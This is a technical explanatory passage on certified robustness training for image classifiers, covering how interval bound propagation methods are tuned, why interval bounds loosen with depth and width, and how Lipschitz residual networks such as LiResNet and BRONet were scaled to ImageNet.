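On TinyImageNet, the combined front contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is better for high standard accuracy, with one network at 42.10% standard and 27.42% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP is better for high certified accuracy. IBP and CROWN-IBP gained several points of standard accuracy from the search but stayed more than eight points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, all four methods contributed to the front, and the differences between them were modest.

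The search improved robustness as well as the number of images that could be certified. The best MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 30.67%. De Palma's MTL-IBP networks averaged only 29.86% accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised their average certified accuracy to match this. Kaulen and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a smaller α and to rescaled perturbation radii during training.

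Like earlier researchers, Kaulen's group tuned on the test set. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a validation set taken from the training images, the resulting networks almost always did worse on the test set. They did not run this check on TinyImageNet, so the size of the bias there is unknown. They treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant because retraining the same settings with another random seed can change the result by about that much.

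Their study does not cover ImageNet64. Repeating it there with 300 trials would take about three years on one GPU, at De Palma's 3.6 days per training run. The ranking of the mixed losses on ImageNet64 is therefore uncertain. SABR's 12.39% in particular may reflect its settings more than what the method can achieve.

### Choosing the loss, the verifier and the regularization

CC-IBP is the natural starting point for ImageNet64 because it has the best result without distillation and its settings are published. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has the best record for certified accuracy and SABR for standard accuracy. Pure IBP still makes sense if the proofs must use only interval arithmetic, for example because the system must certify each new image immediately.

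The verifier should be chosen before α is tuned. De Palma and colleagues note that a less precise verifier needs a larger α, because the network itself must then make the bounds tight. An α tuned for branch-and-bound can be far too small for verification with interval arithmetic.

Very long time limits add little to a comparison of settings. Kaulen and colleagues found the same TinyImageNet fronts with 250 seconds per image as with 1,000. Dropping branch-and-bound is riskier. Among the seven SABR networks on their TinyImageNet front, the ranking by CROWN had a correlation of only 0.39 with the final ranking. Fast bounds can eliminate bad settings, but the last few candidates need to be compared with the verifier that will produce the final figure.

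ℓ1 regularization adds a small multiple of the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. This limits overfitting, and it should also narrow the intervals, because each layer multiplies their half-widths by |W|. Mao and colleagues found that networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly. They tried multipliers of different orders of magnitude until training and validation performance roughly matched. For MTL-IBP they also averaged the weights from different points in training, a technique called stochastic weight averaging. The SABR paper used a multiplier of 10⁻⁶ on TinyImageNet, whereas De Palma used 5 × 10⁻⁵ there and 10⁻⁵ on ImageNet64. The larger dataset probably needs less regularization because its 1.28 million training images are harder to overfit.

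When a batch does not fit in memory, programs usually split it into parts and add up the gradients. Mao's group found that batch normalization in existing code used each part's own statistics, which defeats the purpose of the large batch. They first compute the statistics on the full batch, then use them for both the attack and the bounds. This takes a little extra computation.

The training radius is also worth tuning. Gowal et al. found that training with a larger radius than the one used for testing improved generalization. Kaulen et al. found that how much the radius was scaled strongly affected the balance between standard and certified accuracy for both SABR and MTL-IBP.

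### Setting the weight on the IBP bounds

A value of α that works for one loss can be wrong for another. Suppose the loss is 3 at the attacked image and 50 on the IBP bounds. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP gives

0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 50 = 3.47,

while Exp-IBP gives

3^0.99 × 50^0.01 = 3.09.

Exp-IBP would need an α of about 0.05 to reach 3.47. For the same α, the CC-IBP loss is never larger than the MTL-IBP loss. This fits with De Palma using a slightly larger weight on TinyImageNet for CC-IBP (0.003) than for MTL-IBP (0.002).

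De Palma's tuning rule is to keep lowering α while both standard and certified accuracy improve, and to stop before certified accuracy starts to fall. Going lower still can make sense if standard accuracy matters more, but certified accuracy then falls as standard accuracy rises.

The three accuracies together show whether α is too high or too low. These TinyImageNet networks all use CNN-7, and the rows are ordered roughly by how much the bounds influence training, from least to most.

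| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only, Mao and colleagues | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| SABR, box ratio 0.004, De Palma | 41.13% | 29.77% | 26.46% |
| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |
| SABR, Mao and colleagues | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| IBP only, Mao and colleagues | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |

If α is too low, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack look good but certified accuracy is far below them, with the PGD network as the extreme case. Before raising α, it is worth giving the verifier more time on a few dozen unproved images. If it then proves many of them robust, the time limit was part of the problem.

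If α is too high, certified accuracy nearly equals accuracy under attack, but both are low, as is standard accuracy. The SABR network from Mao's group fits this pattern. Only 0.2% of the images withstood the attack but could not be certified, so a better verifier could hardly have raised certified accuracy. With De Palma's much smaller box, that gap grew to 3.3 points, but certified accuracy was 5.5 points higher and standard accuracy 10.5 points higher. When nearly every image that withstands the attack can be certified, the bounds may therefore have constrained the network too much.

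The certified accuracy of De Palma's SABR network is 1.3 points lower than that of the MTL-IBP network from Mao's group, but its standard accuracy is five points higher. Which network is better depends on the application, so a gap of a few points is not in itself a fault.

On ImageNet64, De Palma's CC-IBP networks have 26.41% standard accuracy, 16.75% accuracy under attack and 13.56% certified accuracy. A perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Most of the room for improvement lies in the roughly 74% of images that the networks misclassify without any attack. The CNN-7 architecture can classify more of these correctly, since an adversarially trained version reached 40.30% standard accuracy, but none of the first 500 test images could be certified for that version.

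## Choosing width and depth for an interval-trained network

Enlarging a network, the usual remedy for high error, helps surprisingly little under IBP. Doubling the width of CNN-7 has mostly raised certified accuracy by less than one point, and networks with more than seven layers have fitted even their training images worse. Much of the difficulty comes from how interval widths grow from layer to layer.

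### Interval growth in a linear network

Take a network with two inputs and no ReLUs, in which every layer has the weight matrix W = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]. The first layer computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂.

If each input can move by r in either direction, h₁ and h₂ can each move by 2r. The second layer computes h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, each of which can also move by only 2r. IBP treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, so it adds their half-widths and gets 4r for each output.

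The same thing happens at greater depth. IBP multiplies the half-widths by |W|, a matrix of ones, so they double at every layer. The exact half-widths depend on the product of the matrices, and since W² is twice the identity matrix, they double only every two layers.

| Layers | IBP half-width | Exact half-width | IBP too wide by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2r | 2r | 1 |
| 2 | 4r | 2r | 2 |
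| 4 | 16r | 4r | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024r | 32r | 32 |

Smaller weights do not help. If we halve every weight, the IBP half-width stays at r at any depth, but the exact half-width shrinks to r/32 after ten layers. The interval is still 32 times too wide, and the differences between images have also shrunk 32-fold.

### Propagation tightness

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, an earlier study from the group behind the CTBENCH benchmark, measured this looseness with a ratio they call propagation tightness. For a linear network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the tightness of each output is

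τ = exact half-width / IBP half-width, with

exact half-width = |W_L ⋯ W₁| r and IBP half-width = |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| r.

A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. The ten-layer example has a tightness of 1/32, or about 0.03.

In a ReLU network, tightness differs from image to image. To estimate it for a given image, one can remove the ReLUs that are off and apply the linear formula to the rest. The result is exact for perturbations too small to switch any ReLU. On a small MNIST network, the error relative to the true tightness from an exact solver was at most 0.5% up to a radius of 0.05, and 2.2% at 0.1.

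They also worked out when IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network. Each input reaches each output along one path per hidden unit, and a path's contribution is the product of its two weights. IBP is exact if and only if, for every input and output, all the nonzero contributions have the same sign. In the example, x₂ reaches the first output through h₁ with a contribution of +1 and through h₂ with −1. The two cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values.

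This condition severely restricts what the network can compute. If none of the weights or combined weights is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the combined d × d matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For d = 512, that is 1,023 out of 262,144, or 0.4%. In an ordinary network, each feature can count for or against each output independently, but a network with exact intervals loses almost all of that freedom. Zero weights relax the condition but leave connections unused.

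### How width, depth and training change tightness

For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and d hidden units between them, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of the expected half-widths is

τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ 1.25/√d,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The exact half-width comes from a sum of d terms with random signs, which grows like √d, while IBP adds d absolute values. With 500 hidden units the tightness is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide.

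Increasing depth reduces tightness more than increasing width does. The tightness of L random layers is at most τ(d) raised to the power L/2, rounded down, where d is the smallest hidden width. For six layers of width 500, this limit is 0.00018. Doubling the width lowers it by a factor of 2.8, while doubling the depth lowers it by a factor of about 5,700. ReLUs help only slightly. A wide two-layer ReLU network is about √2 times as tight as its linear counterpart, because half of its units are off.

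These formulas do not depend on the scale of the random weights. Later IBP methods use an initialization that keeps the interval width roughly constant from layer to layer, like the halved weights in the example, but the authors found that tightness still falls exponentially with depth.

IBP training pushes tightness back up. A version of this has been proved for linear networks. Under the theorem's assumptions, a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the extra loss the intervals add to the ordinary loss never lowers tightness. The assumptions are strong, since they include equal tightness for every input and output, so the measurements are more convincing than the theorem. The table shows results for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. IBP-R is adversarial training with a weak IBP penalty, and its accuracies come from an earlier publication.

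| Training | Tightness, 2/255 | Standard / certified accuracy | Tightness, 8/255 | Standard / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / not reported | 0.007 | 69.3% / not reported |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

Since extra width lowers tightness in a random network, it may seem odd that trained networks need it. The reason is that intervals cope badly with a reduction in dimension. Suppose that all images lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a space with d pixel values, where d is much larger than k. One linear layer can compress each image to k numbers and a second can restore it without error. A box of half-width ε does not survive this. If the subspace has a random orientation, the restored box has an average half-width of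 about

0.64kε with IBP and 0.80√k ε with the best possible box.

For k = 100, these are 64ε and 8ε. Even the tightest box is eight times as wide as the original, because the subspace is not aligned with the sides of the box. A layer that keeps all d dimensions can pass each value through separately and return the box unchanged. A narrow layer can therefore preserve the images but make the intervals around them much wider.

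### Loose bounds, constrained weights and unstable optimization

Loose bounds make IBP training hard to start, but they are a poor explanation for the finished network's low accuracy. After pure IBP training, the intervals in the table above are only 1.25 times too wide at 2/255 and almost exact at 8/255. Xu and colleagues also trained four architectures on two datasets, with IBP and with fused CROWN-IBP, whose tighter bounds raised certified accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. If looseness were limiting the deeper architectures, they should have gained more than CNN-7, but they did not consistently do so.

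The weight constraint explains more of the lost accuracy. In the table, standard accuracy falls every time tightness rises. Mao and colleagues also trained CNN-7 with SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using boxes of different sizes. Smaller boxes reduced tightness and improved both standard and certified accuracy, until the box was 0.4 times the full width and tightness fell below 0.5. CTBENCH compared several methods at small radii, and the networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy.

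At larger radii, a tight network can be worth the loss in standard accuracy. CTBENCH shows no clear relation between tightness and certified accuracy at these radii, and in the table, SABR and IBP have lower standard accuracy than IBP-R at 8/255 but about three points higher certified accuracy.

Gowal and colleagues found that they had to increase the radius gradually, which suggests that optimization is unstable. Training with relaxations tighter than IBP also often gives worse results. Following earlier studies, CTBENCH attributes this to loss surfaces that are less smooth, discontinuous or very sensitive to the weights.

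Better training has also helped more than bigger networks. With pure IBP on CNN-7, Xu and colleagues certified 30.44% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 and 12.04% of TinyImageNet images. With the same type of network and bounds, the training changes from Shi's group raised these figures by 4.5 and 5.8 points, to 34.97% and 17.87%, according to CTBENCH.

The clearest test of depth suggests that both the constraint and the optimization matter. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell. Tightness fell until seven layers and then rose, which they interpret as a sign that the deeper networks were more strongly constrained.

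Lack of capacity cannot be the whole reason, however. After a ReLU, an extra layer that copies its input passes every interval through unchanged. A nine-layer network can therefore reproduce a seven-layer one, including its IBP bounds, if the extra layers keep the same channels and resolution. If the deeper network has lower certified accuracy on the training images, training has failed to find weights that would match the shallower one.

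### Residual and densely connected networks against CNN-7

Xu and colleagues compared CNN-7 with three architectures from ordinary computer vision. WideResNet and ResNeXt have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and ResNeXt also splits each block into parallel groups of filters. In DenseNet, each layer in a block receives the outputs of all earlier layers in that block. The table shows the results with fused CROWN-IBP, at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on TinyImageNet.

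| Architecture | CIFAR-10: standard / certified | TinyImageNet: standard / under attack / certified | Time per TinyImageNet epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 46.29% / 33.38% | 21.58% / 19.04% / 12.69% | 163 s |
| DenseNet | 43.97% / 32.43% | 22.04% / 19.48% / 14.56% | 514 s |
| WideResNet | 46.11% / 32.23% | 27.82% / 20.52% / 15.86% | 636 s |
| ResNeXt | 46.15% / 31.75% | 21.42% / 20.20% / 13.05% | 338 s |

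On CIFAR-10, CNN-7 has the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, WideResNet's certified accuracy is 3.2 points higher than CNN-7's, but it takes almost four times as long to train. Its accuracy under attack is only 1.5 points higher, so a stronger verifier might have narrowed the gap in certified accuracy.

Shi's group trained a CNN-7 with plain IBP, and it certified two points more on TinyImageNet than this WideResNet did with tighter bounds. The ranking of architectures therefore depends on the training method of 2020 and could change with a better one.

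### Wider and deeper versions of CNN-7

Mao and colleagues doubled the width of CNN-7 and left its depth alone. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Training | CNN-7 | Twice the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.93% / 55.85% | 68.06% / 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 78.43% / 60.87% | 80.46% / 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 79.89% / 63.28% |
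| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 47.35% / 34.17% | 47.83% / 33.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 50.78% / 34.12% | 51.56% / 34.95% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.33% / 19.46% | 25.40% / 19.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 28.63% / 21.21% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Standard accuracy rose in every row and certified accuracy in all but one, by 0.15 to 1.16 points. The paper describes gains of this size as comparable to several years of progress in training methods. But they are small relative to the added computation, because doubling the filters in every layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the convolutions.

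Widening the network also brings diminishing returns. On TinyImageNet, going from half the normal width to the full width added about 0.7 points of certified accuracy for both IBP and SABR, and doubling the width again added 0.5 points for IBP and 0.15 for SABR. In a separate test with pure IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising as the width grew from half to 16 times the normal width, but more and more slowly.

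Width matters far more if the network is too narrow to begin with. In a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, widening each layer from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803. This result fits the theorem about reducing dimension, because a layer of 100 units has to compress an image of 784 pixels.

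Careful tuning can improve accuracy more than doubling the width does. Kaulen and colleagues tuned SABR on the standard CNN-7 and reached 80.15% standard and 64.44% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The wider SABR network in the table scores lower on both. On TinyImageNet, tuning SABR improved accuracy many times more than doubling the width did.

The search was also repeated separately for five architectures on CIFAR-10 at 2/255: CNN-7, a narrow and a wide version of it, a shallower CNN5 and a deeper CNN9. The wide CNN-7 gave very strong results across the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy, but it was not always the best. For SABR, the standard CNN-7 made up more than half of the Pareto front, mainly where certified accuracy was high. The MTL-IBP front included three standard CNN-7 networks and one CNN5, and the CROWN-IBP front also included one CNN5. No CNN9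 network is reported on any front.

This comparison is the most informative for mixed losses because each architecture had its own settings. The paper calls it preliminary. The verification limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured the smaller networks.

### Widening before deepening

For a new dataset, it makes sense to tune the standard CNN-7 first, then try doubling its width, and try adding layers last. The theorem on reducing dimension suggests widening the narrowest layers first. In CNN-7, the largest reduction is in the fully connected layer, which reduces 32,768 values to 512 on CIFAR-10. De Palma's ImageNet64 experiments doubled this layer but did not isolate the effect.

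A wider network needs its own α or box ratio, because its intervals tend to be looser and settings tuned for CNN-7 may leave too many images without a proof. It also has more ReLUs for branch-and-bound to split, so a short time limit can understate the improvement.

If the task needs more depth, residual connections are a reasonable choice, but the intervals can still become too wide. A residual block computes x + F(x), and IBP adds the half-widths of the two terms. If the branch F turns a half-width of r into at most 0.1r, ten blocks widen the interval by a factor of at most 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6, which favours branches with small weights. If the branch partly cancels its input, the IBP bound is loose. For example, with F(x) = −x/2, the exact half-width of the output is 0.5r, but IBP gives 1.5r.

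According to Kaulen and colleagues, the usual batch normalization before every ReLU helps by reducing the imbalance between active and inactive units. At test time it only rescales and shifts each channel, so it neither adds nor removes looseness. In the ten-layer example with halved weights, rescaling the outputs to their original size would also stretch the IBP half-width from r to 32r.

### Signs that added capacity is unused

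The most direct way to check whether extra width helps is to measure certified accuracy on the training images. If it does not rise with width, the extra units are not helping the network fit the data, and lowering the weight on the bounds or improving the schedule is more promising than widening the network further. If it rises on the training images but not on the test images, the network is overfitting and needs more regularization or data.

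Tightness, the ratio of an output's exact half-width to its IBP half-width, helps to find the cause. For one image, the exact half-width is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the output's gradient with respect to the pixels, which takes one backward pass to compute. The IBP half-width takes one forward pass with |W| in place of W, through the active ReLUs only. At a small radius, a ratio near 1 suggests that keeping the bounds tight has restricted the network too much. At 8/255, a high ratio is normal, even for good networks.

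The share of active ReLUs is harder to interpret. IBP training tends to switch units off, but this doesn't necessarily waste capacity. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues found that the TAPS and MTL-IBP networks for MNIST at a radius of 0.1 had fewer active units than the IBP network but higher certified accuracy. At 0.3, the same two methods kept more units active than IBP did. A unit that is off for every training image is a clearer sign of wasted capacity, because it contributes nothing to the output and is hard to reactivate. If doubling the width mostly adds such units, the larger network uses more compute without gaining useful capacity.

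## Building a Lipschitz residual network for full-resolution ImageNet

The bound-based results in the previous sections stop at 64 × 64 images. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) scaled Lipschitz networks to full-resolution ImageNet with LiResNet, introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. LiResNet had 45.6% standard accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute, compared with about nine days for branch-and-bound on De Palma's ImageNet64 network.

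Earlier Lipschitz networks were mostly plain stacks of convolutions. Many used orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the length of their input exactly but do not easily fit in memory with 224 × 224 images. Extra layers did not improve their certified accuracy. LiResNet combines a training method that needs little extra memory with a residual block that has a tight Lipschitz bound.

### Why an ordinary residual block has a loose bound

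An ordinary residual block computes r(x) = x + g(x), where the branch g contains two or three convolutions with activations between them. If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, moving x by a distance d moves g(x) by at most Kd, and so moves r(x) by at most d + Kd. The block's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 + K.

This bound is exact only if the two movements point in the same direction. Hu, Zou and colleagues point out that this is unlikely, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If the movements are always perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives a constant of √(1 + K²). For example, if g rotates a two-dimensional input by 90 degrees, it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). The block then outputs (1, 1), which has length 1.41, but the bound allows 2.

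The error multiplies from block to block:

| Constant K of each branch | Bound after 12 blocks, (1 + K)¹² | Constant after 12 blocks if movements are perpendicular | Bound too large by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 1.06 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 130 | 3.8 | 34 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |

In the last row, every certified radius is 64 times too small. Training on a bound this loose encourages the network to shrink its branches, and a block with a tiny branch mostly copies its input.

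### The linear residual block

LiResNet removes the activations from the branch and leaves a single convolution:

r(x) = x + Conv(x) = (I + W)x.

Here W is the convolution written as a matrix and I is the identity matrix. The block is also a convolution, with the same kernel except that 1 is added to the central weight connecting each channel to itself. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of I + W, which is the greatest factor by which the block can stretch a vector. In the rotation example, the constant is exactly √2.

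A stack of linear blocks is equivalent to a single linear map, so a MinMax activation follows each block. MinMax sorts the channels in pairs, turning (5, 3) into (3, 5). Both MinMax and ReLU are 1-Lipschitz, but ReLU zeroes the gradient wherever its input is negative. MinMax preserves the gradient's length because it only reorders values.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can still overestimate the constant of the whole network, because successive layers need not stretch the same direction. The linear block removes only the overestimate within each block.

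A plain convolution can represent everything a linear residual block can, but they train very differently. Hu, Zou and colleagues compared three kinds of block on CIFAR-10, with 256 channels and the same loss. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255.

| Blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual | Linear residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
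| 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |

The plain network could represent the linear residual network, so its failure at 18 blocks is an optimization problem. The shortcut helps gradients reach the early layers. LiResNet also multiplies each branch by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, and by a learned factor per channel. These factors replace the normalization layers of an ordinary residual network.

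Adding depth still gives small gains. Going from 6 to 36 blocks added 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy on TinyImageNet peaked at 24 blocks. Widening a 12-block network from 64 to 512 channels added 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on TinyImageNet.

The ImageNet model has 12 blocks with 588 channels each. Its first layer, the stem, cuts the image into 14 × 14-pixel patches. Each patch has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, so the stem can turn the image into a 16 × 16 map with 588 channels without losing information. After the blocks, two more layers compress the map into 4,096 features, from which the last layer computes the class scores. The network has 86 million parameters, about 37 million of them in the blocks.

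### Power iteration and the GloRo class

Computing all the singular values of a large convolution at every training step would take too long. Power iteration estimates only the largest one. For a matrix M, it starts with a random vector u and repeats

v = Mᵀu / ‖Mᵀu‖, u = Mv / ‖Mv‖,

with uᵀMv as the estimate. Multiplying by Mᵀ is also a convolution, with the kernel flipped and its input and output channels exchanged.

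For M = [[1, 0.5], [0, 1]], starting from u = (1, 0), the first three estimates are 1.204, 1.269 and 1.279. The true value is 1.281, and the 1 + K bound would be 1.5. Weights change little between training steps, so a program can save u and continue from it at the next step. One iteration per step is then enough, according to the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024). However, the estimate approaches the true value from below, and an underestimate could make a certificate invalid. Power iteration must therefore run until it converges before any images are certified.

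LiResNet uses these constants in GloRo, a method that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021. GloRo includes the network's Lipschitz bound in the loss, so training keeps the bound small relative to the margins without forcing each layer to be 1-Lipschitz.

Let fᵢ be the score of class i and wᵢ the weights that compute it from the final features. If the layers before the last one have a combined constant of K₀, the difference between the scores of classes i and j has a constant of at most

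Kⱼᵢ = ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ × K₀.

GloRo then adds an artificial class, written ⊥, whose score is the highest that any rival of the predicted class j could reach within the radius, relative to j:

f⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (fᵢ + εKⱼᵢ).

If fⱼ is at least f⊥, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network outputs ⊥, meaning that it has no certificate.

The constant for each pair of classes can be much smaller than the general √2·L. For example, if K₀ = 1, wⱼ = (1, 0) and wᵢ = (0.6, 0.8), the pair's constant is 0.894 while √2·L is 1.789, so the pairwise formula doubles the certified radius.

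### EMMA and the problem of many classes

The original GloRo loss penalizes the score of ⊥, which depends only on the strongest rival class. Suppressing that class can make another one the strongest rival, which undoes some of the progress. Hu, Zou and colleagues tracked how often an image's strongest rival changed from one epoch to the next. During the first 100 epochs, it changed for more than 30% of TinyImageNet images but only about 10% of CIFAR-10 images. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so each image has more possible rivals.

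Their EMMA loss (efficient margin maximization) pushes back all the rivals at once. For each wrong class i, it computes the radius already certified against that class and limits it to the range from 0 to ε:

κᵢ = (f_y − fᵢ) / K_yi, ε̃ᵢ = min(max(κᵢ, 0), ε),

where y is the correct class. It then raises each rival's score before computing the cross-entropy:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ + ε̃ᵢK_yi − f_y)),

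with the sum running over the wrong classes.

Suppose the correct class has a score of 2.0, two rival classes have scores of 1.7 and 1.0, all the constants K_yi are 1, and ε = 0.5. The certified radii against the rivals are 0.3 and 1.0, so EMMA adds 0.3 to the first rival's score and 0.5 to the second's. The adjusted rival scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.958. Adding the full 0.5 to both scores would give a loss of 1.040, while ordinary cross-entropy gives 0.746.

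EMMA therefore requires only a little more robustness than the network already has. If a wrong class is ahead, EMMA adds nothing, so the network first learns to classify the image correctly. Adding a fixed ε constrained the network more strongly and gave worse results overall. ε̃ᵢ must be held constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the first rival's adjusted score would always equal the correct score, and the loss would provide no signal to lower the rival's score.

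Replacing an earlier GloRo loss with EMMA improved LiResNet's certified accuracy more on datasets with more classes. The gain was 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 to 1.5 on TinyImageNet, where standard accuracy fell by about two points.

EMMA did not remove the difficulty. When Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNet at radius 1 on subsets of ImageNet, both standard and certified accuracy fell by about 30% as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,000. The standard accuracy of a LiResNet trained without regard to robustness fell by about 10%. A likely reason is that robustness requires a gap between every pair of classes, and gaps become harder to find as classes are added.

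### The ImageNet training run

Hu, Zou and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs for 400 epochs with batches of 1,024 images. They used the NAdam optimizer with Lookahead, which regularly averages the current weights with an older copy. They started the learning rate at 0.001 on the smaller datasets and changed only the batch size and number of epochs for ImageNet.

The training radius rose linearly from 0.1ε to 2ε during the first half of the run and then stayed at 2ε. For certification at ε = 36/255, the training radius was therefore 72/255 throughout the second half.

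The run processes 512 million images, five times as many as De Palma's 80-epoch run on ImageNet64. For it to finish in a week on eight GPUs, each GPU must process about 106 images per second, including the backward pass.

### Adding capacity with dense layers

The same group found that LiResNet lacked the capacity even to overfit CIFAR-10. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that each additional block loosens the bound, leaving a very deep network too constrained to use its extra parameters.

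They therefore added eight fully connected layers, each with 2,048 units, near the end of the network. Each layer has 4.2 million weights and uses each weight once per image. A 3 × 3 convolution with 512 channels has 2.4 million weights but applies them at all 256 positions of a 16 × 16 map. The fully connected layer thus has almost twice as many weights but needs less than 1% of the arithmetic.

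GloRo regularization works less well on large dense layers, because power iteration needs more steps to give a reliable gradient in many dimensions. Hu, Leino and colleagues made these layers orthogonal instead. Starting from an unconstrained square matrix V, they use the Cholesky decomposition to find a triangular matrix C with CCᵀ = VVᵀ, then set W = C⁻¹V. The result is orthogonal because

WWᵀ = C⁻¹(VVᵀ)C⁻ᵀ = C⁻¹(CCᵀ)C⁻ᵀ = I.

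Applying this to I + V instead of V gives an orthogonal version of the linear residual block, called a CHORD layer.

On CIFAR-10, the eight dense layers raised certified accuracy from 70.0% to 73.4%. Orthogonalizing the layer before them added 1.1 points, and replacing the eight dense layers with CHORD layers added another 1.1. Sixteen dense layers were only 0.3 points better than eight. All these networks were also trained on generated images.

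The gain on ImageNet was much smaller. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) retrained the version with eight dense layers, using no generated images. It reached 47.3% standard accuracy and 35.3% certified accuracy, the latter 0.3 points higher than the original LiResNet's.

### The block reflector in BRONet

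Hu, Leino and colleagues left the convolutions unconstrained because of the cost of making them orthogonal. BRONet, the network Lai and colleagues built, uses a less expensive orthogonal convolution called the block reflector. It starts from an unconstrained matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting the projection twice reverses that part of the vector and leaves the rest alone. Because projecting twice is the same as projecting once, P² = P and

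W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

W is also symmetric, so WᵀW = I and W preserves lengths.

For V = (1, 2)ᵀ, the formula gives W = [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]], which sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves the perpendicular vector (2, −1) unchanged. If V were square and invertible, W would always be −I and the layer could learn nothing, so n must be smaller than m. A single layer can represent only symmetric orthogonal matrices, but networks of many such layers performed about as well as those with more general orthogonal layers.

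Making a convolution's small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring positions overlap. The Fourier transform separates them. A convolution that wraps around the edges of the image becomes an independent matrix multiplication at each frequency, with one row and one column per channel. The layer works as follows:

1. Pad the feature map and the kernel V with zeros to the same height and width.
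2. Apply the two-dimensional Fourier transform to both.
3. At each frequency, build the reflector from the transformed V and multiply the feature map's channels by it.
4. Apply the inverse Fourier transform.

With the usual scaling, the Fourier transform preserves norms, so the full convolution does too. Removing the padding afterwards cannot increase the output's norm, so the certificate remains valid.

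Working in the Fourier domain takes a lot of computation because every frequency needs its own matrix. A 3 × 3 kernel with 588 input and output channels has 3.1 million weights. For a 16 × 16 map padded to 18 × 18, the corresponding 324 matrices have 112 million complex entries. Symmetry halves this number, but the program must redo the calculation whenever the weights change during training. After training, it can store the result.

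### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every training image a large margin, and prove a lower bound on its average margin loss that rises as its capacity falls. An earlier loss rewarded larger margins without limit, so easy images could dominate the gradient.

Their logit annealing loss reduces the weight of an image as its margin grows. It subtracts an offset ξ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature T, and converts them to probabilities with softmax. If p is the resulting probability of the correct class, then

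loss = −T(1 − p)^β log p.

They set T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With the offset, the correct class must lead by about 2 before it has the highest probability, and the factor (1 − p)^β reduces the loss on images with large margins.

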